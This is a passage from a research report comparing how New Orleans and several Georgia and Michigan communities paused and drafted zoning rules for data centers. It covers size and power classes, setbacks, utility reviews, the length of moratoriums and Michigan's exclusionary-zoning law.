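The report's central finding is that data centers mainly affect utilities rather than neighboring land. Zoning deals with what neighbors notice, such as noise, traffic, lighting and the look of a building. Staff thought small data centers caused few such problems. Their main concern was that data centers employ fewer people than most businesses, so nearby streets would be quieter. A large data center can need more electricity or water than the local system can supply, which affects customers across the city. Hyperion, for example, will use more power than New Orleans does.

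The evidence for the first half of this finding is thin, since staff had no measurements from the four local sites. Staff also recognized that large data centers can be noisy and pollute the air, especially if they generate their own power. But the second half shows a weakness in the city's procedures. New Orleans does not generally use zoning to ration energy or water. When a new building needs a large electrical supply, its owner applies to Entergy. The permitting department does little more than check for what utilities and developers often call a will-serve letter, in which the utility confirms that it intends to serve the customer.

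Staff were less worried about water than some politicians were, including Morrell, who had called the city's water "precious". They wrote that New Orleans, which sits beside large bodies of water, had ample access to it, and that the question was whether the local utility could treat and deliver enough for a given cooling system.

New Orleans has more authority over utilities than Madison does. Its city council regulates them through its own office, whereas an elected state commission regulates them in the rest of Louisiana. The city can therefore examine a data center's electricity use directly instead of relying on limits on floor area.

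### Four classes of data center

Staff proposed sorting data centers by both floor area and power. They would need to stay within both limits for their class:

| Class | Maximum floor area | Maximum power | Where staff would allow it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accessory | 2,000 sq ft, and no more than 25% of the main use's floor area | None given | Alongside the main use it serves |
| Small | 20,000 sq ft | 5 MW | Most commercial, campus and downtown districts, and all industrial districts |
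| Medium | 100,000 sq ft | 20 MW | Industrial districts and one downtown district meant for large bioscience projects |
| Large or hyperscale | Over 100,000 sq ft | Over 20 MW | Nowhere |

Small and medium data centers would be conditional uses everywhere, so each would need the council's approval. Staff considered allowing medium ones in the main downtown district because of one site there, Plaza Tower, but decided against it.

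Before applying, a developer would have to take the project to Entergy, the Sewerage and Water Board and the council's utility office, which would review whether the city could supply it. The application would have to include a statement of that review, plus an impact assessment covering:

- electrical load and water use
- noise at the property line
- backup generators
- traffic
- steps to reduce each of these effects

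The utility review could be strict or a formality, because staff would let the three bodies design their own procedures. Entergy also has an interest in gaining large customers, so the review's strictness would depend largely on the council's utility office.

A data center would also have to be at least 500 feet from any residentially zoned property and, in industrial districts, 500 feet from any other data center. A downtown building could contain only one data center. Developers could generate power on site only as a backup, which would rule out the gas turbines that the Alliance for Affordable Energy blamed for pollution around xAI's data center in Memphis. An operator who later wanted more space, electricity or water would have to return to the council, so a company could not get a small project approved and then fill the building with more powerful equipment.

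The draft's definitions leave a gap, however. Staff defined the banned class as data centers that exceed 100,000 square feet *and* 20 MW. An 80,000-square-foot building that drew 40 MW would use too much power to count as medium but would be too small to count as large. It would fall into none of the classes, so the ban as written would not cover it. Staff presumably meant "or", since the report treats everything above the medium class as prohibited. But Morrell wanted the definitions to close this kind of gap, and it could matter in practice. The medium limits work out to 200 watts per square foot, the same as Project Sail in Georgia, and a building with denser equipment would reach 20 MW before it reached 100,000 square feet.

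### The December proposal

The planning commission discussed the report on 28 July and seemed ready to approve it, but a procedural problem delayed the vote until 25 August. Few people attended the meeting, which surprised some of those present, given how unpopular data centers had become.

Council members Hughes and Morrell then proposed a ban on data centers larger than 80,000 square feet on 3 December, according to Mckendry (2026), in *New Orleans council proposes ban on large data centers*. The staff's limit was 100,000. The council compared its cap with Meta's project in Richland Parish, which it put at about 10 million square feet, or 125 times the cap. Planning staff had put the project at 4 million square feet in July.

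Under the proposal, no data center could go ahead by right. Each project would require at least four public meetings, starting with one in the neighborhood, and Entergy and the Sewerage and Water Board would have to testify about the electricity and water it would need. Staff had asked for a written statement of the utilities' review, but public testimony would let residents and council members question the utilities directly. The proposal keeps the 500-foot distance from residential zoning.

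Lowering the cap makes little difference to hyperscale projects, which are far too large for either limit. The new cap is close to Madison's proposed maximum of 75,000 square feet. At Project Sail's density, an 80,000-square-foot building would draw 16 MW. With denser equipment it could draw far more, so megawatts are a better measure than square feet if the main problem is the load on utilities. The council's decision on whether to keep the staff's separate power limits may therefore matter more than the 20,000 square feet it took off the cap.

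The distance rule would probably stop a project like the one that prompted the moratorium, even if the council agreed to rezone the land. MS Solar Grid Data's two plots adjoined a residential neighborhood, according to Hebert, so homes would have been well within 500 feet. Under the staff's version, commercial zoning would also have limited the company to a small data center of 20,000 square feet.

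The proposal is still not the complete ban that many residents asked for and some council members seemed to promise in January. With the council's approval, a company could put a modest data center in an empty downtown office, as staff had suggested. Adun and the Sierra Club were right that defining data centers would create a way to approve them, but the process would be slow and public, and the kind of project they most feared would not be eligible.

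A joint council committee will hear public comments on 10 December, and the full council will vote at a later date. After the hearing, council members will have about eight months to finish if the pause lasts until August 2027, or seven weeks if it ends on the date in the January agenda.

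## Roswell and Griffin, Georgia: short pauses in a fast-growing market

Madison and New Orleans each chose a year-long pause, but most Georgia governments started with six months or less. Roswell, a suburb north of Atlanta, adopted a 90-day pause on 12 January 2026. Griffin, a smaller city south of Atlanta, followed the next day with a 180-day pause. Roswell had no new rules when its 90 days ran out, and in June the council extended the pause to 20 September.

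### The market around Atlanta

Georgia had more than 60 data centers operating in January 2026 and 35 under construction, according to a University of Georgia report cited in 95.5 WSB's *Roswell becomes latest metro Atlanta city to pause new data centers*. Companies had announced nearly 250 more. Most were in metro Atlanta, particularly in Fulton County, which includes Roswell, and in Douglas, Fayette and Cobb counties. Developers don't build everything they announce, but building a quarter of the announced projects would roughly double the number operating.

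In Troup County, on the Alabama border, a developer proposed a $9.7 billion campus called Project West that would draw nearly 600 MW. In Lamar County, officials learned that Amazon's cloud computing business had bought about 985 acres for about $270 million. Both counties adopted pauses in September 2025.

According to mjbommar's inventory, at least 13 Georgia cities and counties had adopted a pause by the time Roswell voted, including Douglas, Coweta and DeKalb counties. The actual number was probably higher, since WSB-TV (2026) also named the city of Atlanta, which the inventory leaves out. By the end of April, the inventory listed 24.

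Neither Roswell nor Griffin had a known data center project. Their councils were reacting to events elsewhere in the region, much as Madison's had reacted to events in DeForest.

### Roswell: from 90 days to eight months

Just after taking office, Roswell's mayor and council unanimously adopted a "temporary emergency moratorium". The city would not accept or approve applications for new data centers until 12 April. Meanwhile, its Community Development Department would review the Unified Development Code, which combines zoning with the city's other development rules, and recommend changes.

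Officials wanted to study how data centers would affect utilities, the power grid, and the environment, including the Chattahoochee River watershed, and whether Roswell was a suitable place for them at all. Councilmember Sarah Beeson said the code had to be able to handle data centers without overwhelming local utilities, according to Hoodline's *Roswell Doubles Down on Data Center Freeze as City Pumps the Brakes* (2026), an AI-assisted article. Mayor Mary Robichaux described the pause as a way to gather facts, and the city said it would not necessarily lead to restrictions or a ban.

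Derek Wood, a resident who supported the pause, told 95.5 WSB that a data center might bring in attractive revenue at first but that people in Roswell would regret it in 30 years. He thought it would take up a lot of land and employ few people, "mostly the security guards".

Roswell's pause was still in force in June, although the inventory lists it as expired in April, so the council must have renewed it in the spring. By early June, staff had produced a 27-page research report, and the planning commission had a proposed text amendment that would add "data center" to the code as a use. The commission considered the amendment at a special meeting and unanimously postponed the decision until 16 June, according to Threecap's *Planning Commission Special Called Meeting* (2026), an automated summary of city records.

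On 22 June the council extended the pause by 90 days to allow more work on the ordinance, according to Govly's *Roswell City Council* (2026). The council's agenda, cited in Threecap's *Mayor and Council* (2026), put the new end date at 20 September, though Hoodline had reported that staff would ask for an extension only to 26 June. The extension brought the pause to just over eight months, nearly three times its original length.

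It is unclear whether the council then adopted rules, renewed the pause again or let it expire. If the pause expired with the code unchanged, staff would still have to decide which existing category a data center belonged in, the problem the pause was supposed to solve.

Milton, which borders Roswell, started with an even shorter pause. Its council unanimously approved a 30-day moratorium in June 2026 (WSB-TV, *Metro area city council votes unanimously to enact 30-day data center moratorium*, 2026) and extended it in July (City of Milton, 2026).

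### Griffin: data centers and cryptocurrency mines

Griffin's council voted 7–0 for a resolution on "Technological Facilities", a term that covers both data centers and cryptocurrency mines. Both house many computers that need a lot of power and cooling, so a pause on data centers alone would still have allowed a cryptocurrency mine with much the same effects on its neighbors.

The resolution stopped permits and applications for these facilities in general, according to WSB-TV (2026). DeKalb County, just east of Atlanta, was more specific when it renewed its own pause in December 2025. The DeKalb County (2025) resolution covers both new data centers and expansions of existing ones, and it names six kinds of application:

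- special land use permits, the usual Georgia name for special use permits
- rezonings
- land disturbance permits, which allow clearing and grading
- building permits
- business licenses
- certificates of occupancy

A list like this matters most for existing buildings. A company that wanted to put servers in an empty warehouse might not need to rezone or clear land, but it would still need a business license and probably a certificate of occupancy. Savannah drafted a pause that would prohibit owners from turning warehouses and other industrial buildings of 200,000 square feet or more into data centers, according to the City of Savannah.

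Griffin's code did not specifically allow technological facilities, either by right or with a special use permit. In the resolution, the council accepted that these facilities were a legitimate land use that it could not prohibit altogether, although they "can be reasonably regulated". The omission was therefore a legal risk because it could be read as a ban, and the city needed to decide where to allow them.

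Staff were to study how other governments in the region had handled data centers and to address power, water, noise and traffic. They would also consider requiring a special use permit for each project.

The city of Fayetteville, also south of Atlanta, adopted a 90-day pause on 29 January, while a developer was seeking approval for a data center there. By 5 March it had replaced the pause with an ordinance that prohibits new data centers in every zoning district. If Griffin's council was right about the law, Fayetteville's ban could be open to challenge.

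Griffin's pause was due to end around 12 July. As in Roswell, it is unclear whether the city renewed it or adopted rules. If it did neither, the code would still not allow data centers anywhere, even though the council had conceded in writing that it could not keep them out entirely.

### Why DeKalb County kept renewing

DeKalb County is the best-documented example of a short pause in Georgia becoming a long one. It adopted a 100-day pause in the summer of 2025. The affected projects included a proposed campus of about a million square feet on 95 acres in Ellenwood. Officials worried about water, stormwater, noise, diesel exhaust from generators and the effect on utility bills.

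In September 2025, DeKalb County staff asked the planning commission to recommend a first version of the rules. The commission voted 9–0 for a "full-cycle deferral", which moved the matter to the county's November round of zoning decisions (DeKalb County, 2025). Staff recommended approval again in January 2026 (DeKalb County, 2026), but the county still had no ordinance by June.

Commissioners had to keep extending the pause while this went on. In October they extended it to 16 December, according to Soar's *Commission extends data-center moratorium to Dec. 16* (2025). In December they extended it to 26 March 2026, and another extension took it to 23 June. On 9 June they added 100 days, to 30 September, according to WABE's *DeKalb County Commission extends data center moratorium* (2026). The five installments committed the county to about 15 months of pauses, longer than the original one-year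 pauses in Madison and New Orleans.

At the June meeting, Commissioner Ted Terry moved to extend the pause for a year, and Commissioner Michelle Long Spears suggested nine months. The county attorney advised them to listen to planning staff about how much time the ordinance needed. The nine-month motion failed, and the commission settled on 100 days.

The attorney's advice helps explain why Georgia pauses are so short. Courts look at whether a pause's length suits the work being done, so the safest length is one that staff can defend. Savannah's draft pause, which would last 155 days with an option to extend, cites the Georgia Supreme Court's decision in *City of Roswell v. Outdoor Systems* as support for pauses that are temporary, reasonable and limited.

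Public notice is probably another reason. Several Georgia governments seem to have used a brief emergency pause while they arranged a hearing on a longer one. Newton County, east of Atlanta, began with an emergency pause of about a month in February 2026 and later extended it to October. Bulloch County adopted a 90-day pause in February and scheduled a hearing for May, after which it could extend the pause. Jones County had already had to rescind its data center rules because of faulty notice, which gave other counties reason to be careful.

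mjbommar's inventory gives the original length of 22 Georgia pauses, and 20 of them were for about six months or less. The exceptions were Thomas County, which chose a year, and Decatur County, which set no end date. Neither county is near Atlanta or had a data center proposal at the time.

### The rules DeKalb rejected

DeKalb's final draft would have sorted data centers into five classes by floor area. It also took account of whether a site had its own substation, the equipment that converts high-voltage electricity for local use. DeKalb County's *Data Center Text Amendment* (2026) describes the classes:

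| Class | Floor area (sq ft) | Own substation? | Office districts | Industrial districts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accessory | Under 2,000 | No | Allowed alongside a main use | Not listed separately |
| Minor | Under 20,000 | No | Special permit | By right |
| Medium | 20,000 to 99,999 | No | Special permit | Special permit |
| Major | 100,000 to 499,999 | Yes | Not allowed | Special permit |
| Campus | Up to 1,000,000, in one or more buildings | Not specified | Not allowed | Special permit |

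Major data centers and campuses would also have needed a site that the county's long-term land use plan designated for industry.

A new data center in an industrial area would have had to be at least 500 feet from any property zoned residential, or 300 feet where a highway or major road ran along the boundary. It would also have had to be 750 feet from county parks and trails. No data center would have been allowed within half a mile of a high-capacity transit stop, presumably because the county wanted that land for housing, shops and offices.

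Developers would have had to use closed-loop cooling, which recirculates water, or another system the county's water department accepted as saving water. Each application would have needed eight plans and studies, covering subjects including noise, water, energy and the effect on transmission lines. The county would have measured noise on both the usual A-weighted scale and the C-weighted scale, which picks up more of the low hum from cooling equipment.

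The first three size limits in DeKalb's draft, at 2,000, 20,000 and 100,000 square feet, match those New Orleans planning staff proposed in July 2026. New Orleans staff wanted to ban anything larger, but DeKalb would have considered campuses of up to a million square feet, more than 13 times Madison's proposed maximum. The Ellenwood proposal was roughly a million square feet, so the draft would not have ruled it out on size alone.

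DeKalb's definitions also had a gap much like the one in New Orleans. An 80,000-square-foot building with its own substation was too small to be a major data center, and its substation ruled it out as a medium one, so the county would have had no clear rules for it.

On 23 June, the commissioners rejected the ordinance, two weeks after extending the pause so that staff could finish it. In DeKalb County's *Data Center Text Amendment Update*, the planning department defended its research but acknowledged that the project had been "unable to capture all the concerns of the community". It did not specify those concerns. Residents who wanted to keep large data centers out would have had good reason to oppose a draft that allowed them.

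After the vote, the county had a pause but no ordinance close to adoption. In November, 95.5 WSB's *As Georgia communities restrict data centers, one city considers lifting its ban* (2026) still listed DeKalb among the counties with pauses, which suggests that commissioners had renewed the pause again after September.

The county's pause applies only outside city limits, so cities in DeKalb have to act for themselves. Chamblee did so on 21 July, four weeks after the county rejected its draft. The city stopped taking applications for new data centers for 180 days while it reviewed its code, according to Rough Draft Atlanta (2026).

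### What a 90-day pause can achieve

A 90-day pause is long enough to write a simple rule. Fayetteville needed only five weeks, because a complete ban requires little more than a definition of data centers. The city did not have to decide how far data centers should be from homes, how loud they could be or what studies a developer should submit.

More detailed rules generally took longer. Athens-Clarke County, about 70 miles east of Atlanta, adopted a pause of about three months on 2 December 2025, extended it in March and approved its rules on 7 April. The rules allow data centers only in heavy industrial zones, with closed-loop cooling and closer review. The commissioners immediately asked the planning commission to draft more rules, including limits on size and clustering, energy and water plans, and community benefit requirements, according to Grady Newsource's *Athens Mayor, Commissioners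 To Decide Future Of Data Center Moratorium* (2026).

Social Circle, a small city east of Atlanta, imposed a 90-day moratorium in September 2025 because of a string of data center requests. It then extended the moratorium by up to 90 days, according to The Covington News' *Social Circle extends moratorium on new data center applications*. The city's permanent rules require a special use permit even in industrial zones, as well as impact studies and emergency plans, and they set noise standards. Coweta County's 180-day moratorium expired six weeks before the county adopted its ordinance.

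Planning commission schedules make a 90-day pause especially tight. In DeKalb, a single planning commission vote postponed a decision from September to November, a delay that would have used up about two-thirds of a 90-day pause. Roswell's planning commission was still putting off its recommendation almost five months after the city's pause began. A city that wants to hold hearings and consider its planning commission's advice will probably have to renew a 90-day pause at least once.

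A short pause keeps developers from filing under the old rules while it lasts. Renewals also force elected officials to explain in public, every few months, why the new rules are not ready. But a missed renewal or a lost vote could let developers apply again. Developers also can't tell from the official end date when they will be able to apply.

Georgia governments turned to longer pauses later in 2026. In August, Cherokee County, north of Atlanta, still had no data center ordinance and more than doubled the length of its pause, according to WSB-TV's *Data center moratorium more than doubled after metro Atlanta commission vote* (2026). East Cobb News reported that neighboring Cobb County extended its pause from a maximum of six months to a year, ending on 24 February 2027, and that staff gave no timetable for the new rules.

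Marietta, in Cobb County, went furthest. It adopted a six-month pause in July, and by 12 November the council had a proposal to end it. The proposal would have required special permits for data centers and restricted them to heavily industrial areas. Mayor Steve Tumlin said the city's own electric utility could not support a project larger than 20 MW, so the 250-to-500 MW campuses that other places feared were "really off the table".

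After hearing from residents, Marietta's council unanimously extended the pause through 2027 instead, according to 95.5 WSB's *Marietta City Council unanimously extends data center moratorium through 2027* (2026). The city already had a draft, so it could no longer say that it needed time to write one. It may have good reasons to improve that draft, but a pause of nearly a year and a half will be harder to defend as a drafting period than Roswell's original 90 days.

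### The bills for a statewide halt

Either of two bills in Georgia's 2026 legislative session would have replaced these local pauses with a statewide one. One would have halted new data centers until March 2027, and its sponsor said in January that it had support from both parties. The other, H.B. 1059, would have barred local governments from permitting data centers until December 2028, nearly three years after Roswell's vote.

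A statewide halt would have prevented developers from moving to another county whenever one adopted a pause. It would also have spared small planning departments from renewing their own moratoriums every few months. But H.B. 1059 would have overruled places that wanted data centers for the tax revenue, and even the shorter halt would have applied to cities that were happy with their existing rules.

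Neither halt took effect. After the session ended, Marietta approved an 18-megawatt data center for Prime Storage, which H.B. 1059 would have prohibited. The city's own pause exempted the project. Georgia's two-year legislative term ended with the 2026 session, so supporters of a statewide halt would have to introduce a new bill in 2027.

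## Michigan: Northville, Saline, Oneida Township and Solon Township

Griffin's council conceded that it could regulate data centers but not keep them out altogether. Michigan's zoning statute sets a similar limit. In 2025 a developer invoked the statute against Saline Township, a rural community near Ann Arbor that had refused to rezone farmland for a very large data center. The township settled, and the developer is now building.

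Other Michigan communities took note, and Northville, the City of Saline, Oneida Township and Solon Township all paused approvals early in 2026.

### The lawsuit against Saline Township

The developer, Related Digital, wanted to build a data center for Oracle, which would use it to supply computing power to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Related Digital asked the township to rezone 525 acres north of the highway US-12. On 13 August 2025, after a three-hour meeting, the township board voted unanimously to postpone its decision until 10 September, according to Sheldon (2025), in *Saline Township Board Delays Related Digital Data Center Rezoning Decision to September*.

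The board then refused the rezoning. Related Digital sued, claiming that the refusal was exclusionary zoning, which means unlawfully shutting a legitimate land use out of a community. The two sides soon settled, according to Michigan Public's *Saline Township approves smaller-than-planned tax breaks for Open AI data center*. The township agreed to let the project go ahead, and Related Digital agreed to:

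- invest $10 million in the township
- protect the area's water
- set up a fund to pay for decommissioning the site

The settlement also required the township to grant a property tax break, which led to another dispute in July 2026. The project was originally planned at $4.8 billion, but Oracle now valued it at $43 billion and wanted a 50% tax cut for 12 years on the higher figure. This would have saved the companies $147 million a year. According to *As data centers grow in Michigan, officials ask* (Gardner, 2026), the tax cut appeared to be the largest local tax break in Michigan's history. A 2025 state law already exempted such projects from state and local use taxes.

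The township could not easily refuse the tax break because a court order now backed the settlement. Township supervisor Tom Hammond said that denying the tax break and stopping the development "would be a violation". On 14 July the board unanimously approved the tax break but applied it only to the original $4.8 billion (Lee, 2026, *Saline Township board approves Oracle tax abatement*). That reduced its value to less than $20 million a year, according to *Massive data center wins local tax break* (Gardner, 2026). The board also added a clawback, which lets local governments demand repayment if the project fails to meet certain conditions.

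By then construction was well under way at the site, which the companies call The Barn. OpenAI and its partners held a groundbreaking ceremony on 1 June. Later that month the township's engineer said two inspectors were on the site every day, according to The Sun Times News' *Saline Township Approves Industrial Moratorium as Data Center Work Continues* (2026). Residents had reported trucks using the wrong roads and a problem with lighting. The township had asked for more frequent groundwater readings and planned to hire its own acoustics firm, at the developer's expense, to check the developer's noise studies.

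Oracle says the cooling system will recirculate its water and need to be filled only once for operations, according to WJR's *Oracle Details Benefits, Resource Plans for Saline Data Center Project* (2026). Oracle also says it will pay for its own electricity.

On 10 June 2026, nearly ten months after first putting off the rezoning, the township board paused industrial development for a year while it wrote new zoning rules. Officials did not expect the pause to affect The Barn.

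### What a developer has to show

The rule against exclusionary zoning is in section 207 of the Michigan Zoning Enabling Act, the state law that governs local zoning. A developer who challenges a zoning rule or decision under it has to show that:

- the community has totally excluded a land use, as opposed to limiting where it can go
- there is a demonstrated need for that use in the community or the surrounding area

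Baldori Law's *Michigan Data Center Project Tracker* (2026) explains that the community can still win if it has no appropriate location for the use or the use is unlawful.

A township could contest each of these points. Refusing to rezone one farm does not exclude data centers if the code allows them elsewhere. But many Michigan codes did not mention data centers, so a developer could argue that any refusal was a total exclusion.

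Need is harder to determine. A landfill has to be fairly close to the people who use it, but a data center can serve customers hundreds of miles away. A township could therefore argue that the data center does not need to be in its area. The developer might answer that it has customers and a utility willing to supply the power.

A township of farms and houses might also argue that it has no appropriate location for a data center. Michael Homier, a lawyer who advises Michigan municipalities on data centers, told Michigan Public that some places may lack suitable land or resources. He thought industrial or previously developed land could be a better site than the middle of rural Michigan.

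Saline Township settled, so its case did not establish how courts would answer these questions. The case still showed how quickly a small township could lose control of a decision, as the board went from refusing the project to being under a court order to approve it and grant it a tax break.

The settlement gave the township some protections that ordinary zoning might not have. Madison's officials, for example, say they cannot require community payments as a condition of zoning approval. The settlement also limited noise from The Barn to 55 decibels, while the township's draft noise ordinance would allow 65 decibels at the property line, according to The Sun Times News' *Ordinances Reviewed by Saline Twp. Planning Commission* (2026). People generally hear a ten-decibel increase as a doubling in loudness.

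Catherine Mullhaupt of the Michigan Townships Association told Michigan Public that people often wrongly believe a municipality can simply ban data centers. Baldori Law cautions that the statute does not require every township to accept every proposal, either. A township can turn down a badly placed project or confine data centers to a few industrial sites, but it takes a much bigger legal risk if its code allows them nowhere.

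Clark Township, in the Upper Peninsula, may test that limit. It has drafted an ordinance that would ban commercial data centers and cryptocurrency mines but allow small server installations that support another business, according to mjbommar. If a developer sued, a court might have to decide whether commercial data centers are a separate land use. If they are, the exception for small server installations would not make the ban legal.

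### Northville: a pause before any proposal

Northville, a small city northwest of Detroit, unanimously adopted a 12-month pause on data centers and "similar industrial facilities". WXYZ reported that Northville was the first community in southeast Michigan to act before receiving a proposal, but Pittsfield Township, near Ann Arbor, had apparently done so in November 2025.

Justin Quagliata, the city's community development director, told the council that the zoning code did not define large data centers or address them directly, which could lead to legal disputes. He said other communities were trying to regulate data centers after developers had already proposed them. Residents were protesting a proposed data center in Lyon Township, and another developer wanted to build one on about 280 acres in Van Buren Township.

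A 280-acre campus would be hard to fit into Northville because it would take up more than a fifth of the city's roughly two square miles. The pause was more likely to affect a smaller project, such as a data center in a converted building.

Councilman Andrew Krenz seemed to have this in mind when he asked for rules to stop existing businesses from rebranding themselves as permitted uses. The Eagle reported that he wanted the code to be based on a data center's infrastructure and not just the label on the business. New Orleans officials had the same worry.

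Mayor Brian Turnbull did not want data centers to drain local rivers for cooling. "We're here because of our four rivers", he said. A data center's water use depends heavily on its cooling system, so the city could address his concern more precisely by regulating cooling than by limiting floor area.

Northville's staff were to start by reviewing the code, and it is unclear how far they have got. The pause is due to end in early January 2027. If the council has not adopted new rules or extended the pause by then, a developer could apply under the existing code, which Quagliata warned about.

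### The City of Saline: next door to The Barn

The City of Saline is a separate municipality from Saline Township, with its own council and zoning code. Companies and news outlets often describe The Barn as being "in Saline", but it is in the township, so the city's pause does not apply to it.

Saline Township's experience was the main reason for the City of Saline's data center moratorium. Council member Jim Dell'Orco said before the unanimous vote on 12 January, "Given what Saline township has experienced, I think this is a wise move", according to The Sun Times News' *City of Saline Passes Temporary Data Center Moratorium* (2026).

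Dell'Orco also expected The Barn to attract other businesses, such as battery storage and construction companies, and wanted the city to consider how they might affect its industrial parks. This may be the more practical concern for the city, since these businesses could fit on much smaller sites than a hyperscale campus. But the resolution paused only data centers, so it would not stop a battery company from applying.

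The resolution directed staff to study the law and propose a plan to the council for amending the zoning code or other city ordinances. The pause was easier to defend because the city had committed in writing to the work that justified it. The planning commission was to study the issue and make recommendations.

The pause ends on 12 January 2027, and City Manager Dan Swallow hoped to have ordinance language ready by then. It is unclear whether the city has done so. If not, the city will need to show progress to justify an extension.

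### Oneida Township: a farmer's tip

Oneida Township is in Eaton County, west of Lansing. A farmer told officials there that someone had asked to buy his land for a data center. "We were alerted and we wanted to act right away," Supervisor Rick Jones told FOX 47 News.

On 9 December 2025, the Oneida Charter Township board told the planning commission to start work on a data center ordinance, according to the township's *DRAFT 2025 12 09 Draft Regular Board Meeting updated* (2026). Three weeks later, on 30 December, the board discussed an attorney's opinion on data centers at a 36-minute afternoon meeting and voted to prepare a moratorium. The township's *2025 12 30 Draft Regular Board Meeting* (2026) records the motion but not the attorney's advice.

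The board most likely adopted the pause at its meeting on 13 January 2026. Oneida Charter Township's *DRAFT 2026 02 10 Regular Board Meeting Minutes* (2026) shows no vote on data centers at the next regular meeting, though the board may have adopted the pause at a special meeting in between.

The unanimous vote stopped permits and approvals for six months. Jones said the township would use the time to write a law about where data centers could go, "preferably industrial land and not farm land". He thought the country probably needed data centers but that their demand for energy and water made location important.

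The planning commission had a draft ordinance by 10 March and planned to start discussing it in April, according to Oneida Charter Township's *DRAFT 2026 03 10 Regular Board Meeting Minutes* (2026). That left about three months of the pause. The commission was also rewriting the rest of the township's zoning code and had reached the chapter on special land uses, Michigan's term for uses that need a special permit. This may have made it easier to fit data centers into the new chapter, but it gave a small commission two large jobs at once.

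Counted from 13 January, the six-month pause would have ended on 13 July. It is unclear whether the board adopted the ordinance by then, extended the pause or let it lapse. Unlike Northville and the City of Saline, Oneida knew that someone had been looking for land there, so a lapse would have been riskier.

### Solon Township: from 90 days to a year

Michigan has two Solon Townships. The one that paused data centers is in Kent County, north of Grand Rapids, and the other is in Leelanau County.

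Residents of Solon Township, in Kent County, had heard about a possible data center on local farmland. According to the township's *PC Minutes Jan 28th 2026* (2026), an attorney told the planning commission on 28 January that the zoning code did not address very large data centers, "and this is an issue", and offered to prepare an ordinance for its February meeting. FOX 17 reported that hundreds of people attended the meeting at which the commission recommended a 90-day pause.

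Solon Township's board thought 90 days was too short. On 9 February it voted 5–0 for six months, according to its *February 9 2026 Board Mtg Minutes* (2026). The township ended up needing more than six months.

A Solon Township planning subcommittee worked through several drafts of a zoning amendment while residents watched closely. The second, *Draft Zoning Ordinance Amendment regarding Data Centers* (2026), dates from 25 March. By 27 May the subcommittee had recommended a fifth, which the township published as *Draft 5 Zoning Ordinance Amendment regarding Data Centers* (2026). Like Griffin's pause, the drafts covered cryptocurrency mining ("digital mining") as well as data centers.

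Solon Township's *Notice of Public Hearing of the Township of Solon Planning Commission* (2026) set a hearing for 24 June on a proposed data center ordinance. The ordinance would add a section to the zoning code that defines four kinds of data center: accessory, small-scale, medium-scale and hyperscale. New Orleans planning staff proposed much the same four classes a month later.

Residents' concerns in May included water, the loss of Cedar Creek, disruption during construction and the accuracy of environmental studies. Some lived in the Cedarfield development and feared that the same company might buy it. Others asked whether the township could extend the pause beyond six months.

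At the June hearing, Linda Blanchard, whose family's roofing business borders the possible site, said a road to the data center would cross her property. She nonetheless asked residents to stop blaming officials and work with them. She wanted a longer pause, a strong ordinance and better outside experts, according to Solon Township's *Planning Commission Meeting Minutes June 24th 2026* (2026).

The board gave her the first of these on 13 July, when it voted 5–0 to extend the pause by six months. Trustee Hoskins said the total would be 12 months, because "otherwise we could be setting ourselves up for a lawsuit", according to Solon Township's *July 13 2026 Board Mtg Minutes* (2026). Keeping to 12 months was cautious but sensible, given the Michigan case law on pauses of up to a year. Christopher Patterson, a lawyer who works with Michigan municipalities, had told Michigan Public that even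 a year could be a "pretty tight timeline" for writing rules.

The extension runs to 9 February 2027 and covers applications for zoning and building review. As of September, Baldori Law could not confirm that any draft had followed the fifth or that an ordinance had been adopted.

Solon has the longest time left of the four:

| Place | Adopted | Original length | Extended? | End date | Known work on new rules |
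|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northville | By 6 January 2026 | 12 months | None reported | Early January 2027 | Staff review of the code |
| City of Saline | 12 January 2026 | 12 months | None reported | 12 January 2027 | Staff and planning commission study |
| Oneida Township | Probably 13 January 2026 | 6 months | None reported | Probably 13 July 2026 | Draft ordinance by March |
| Solon Township | 9 February 2026 | 6 months | Yes, by 6 months | 9 February 2027 | Fifth draft in May, public hearing in June |

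### Who did the work and who paid

Unlike Madison, which has a planning department to write its data center rules, a Michigan township may have only a part-time planning commission, a zoning administrator and a lawyer it hires as needed. Patterson said the work starts with the master plan, a long-range document that every Michigan municipality with zoning must have. The township uses it to decide where data centers might fit, then drafts rules for particular districts. Many townships also study noise, water and electric grid capacity.

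Solon relied on its attorney to draft the rules and on its planning subcommittee to revise them. Some retired residents offered to help the subcommittee and were frustrated when they got no response, according to Solon Township's *PC Meeting Minutes May 27th 2026* (2026). By June, Blanchard said the township had asked her and her brother to work with the subcommittee and a volunteer group that opposed the data center. Volunteers know the area well and can save a township money, but a developer could later argue that opponents of its project had helped write the rules.

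Oneida also used an attorney. The minutes of its December, February and March meetings show no separate budget for the data center ordinance, which suggests that the township paid for the work from its ordinary funds. The board does not seem to have expected a large bill. At the meeting where it ordered work on the ordinance, it also voted 6–1 to halve the administrative fee on summer tax bills. It also adopted a fee schedule for zoning amendments, which could help recover costs from future applicants.

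Lodi Township sent its zoning amendments to consultants as well as its planning commission. In August, Williamstown Township's planning commission voted 9–0 to postpone its draft rules so it could compare them with a model from the Michigan Townships Association, according to draft minutes cited by Baldori Law. With a shared model, a township doesn't have to pay a lawyer to draft rules from scratch, but it still has to adapt the model to local land and utilities.

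Microsoft had proposed a data center in Lowell Township, east of Grand Rapids. The township used an advisory committee, and in November it presented a proposed ordinance of nearly 30 pages, according to *Lowell Township leaders review proposed ordinance for potential data center developments* (Meyer, 2026).

Saline Township could make the developer pay for an acoustics review because it already had a project. A township that writes its rules before anyone applies avoids the pressure of a pending project, but it usually has to pay for the work itself.

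### More than 50 pauses by the summer

The number of Michigan pauses roughly doubled between February and June 2026:

| Date | Count | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 27 February | At least 27 communities, 25 of them confirmed | WKAR |
| Late April | 34 measures listed, 29 of them in force | mjbommar |
| Late June | At least 52 communities | Michigan Public |

These counts are not fully comparable. The April inventory includes a Native American tribe, a water utility and a request from Detroit's city council that the mayor had not acted on. It also cites an MLive tally of 51 jurisdictions, so the inventory was probably incomplete and much of the increase may have come before May.

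Of the 25 pauses that WKAR confirmed, 17 dated from January or February 2026. Michigan's pauses tended to be longer than Georgia's. Among pauses with a known length, 10 of Michigan's 24 lasted a year or more, compared with one of Georgia's 22.

Some pauses came too late to stop the projects that had alarmed residents. Lyon Township adopted a 180-day pause in May, after it had already approved Project Flex, a planned 1.8-million-square-foot campus. In October, Van Buren Township's planning commission approved the site plan for a 1-gigawatt Google data center. That cleared the last major local hurdle for what would be Michigan's second hyperscale data center, according to *Township vote paves way for Michigan’s second hyperscale data center* (House, 2026).

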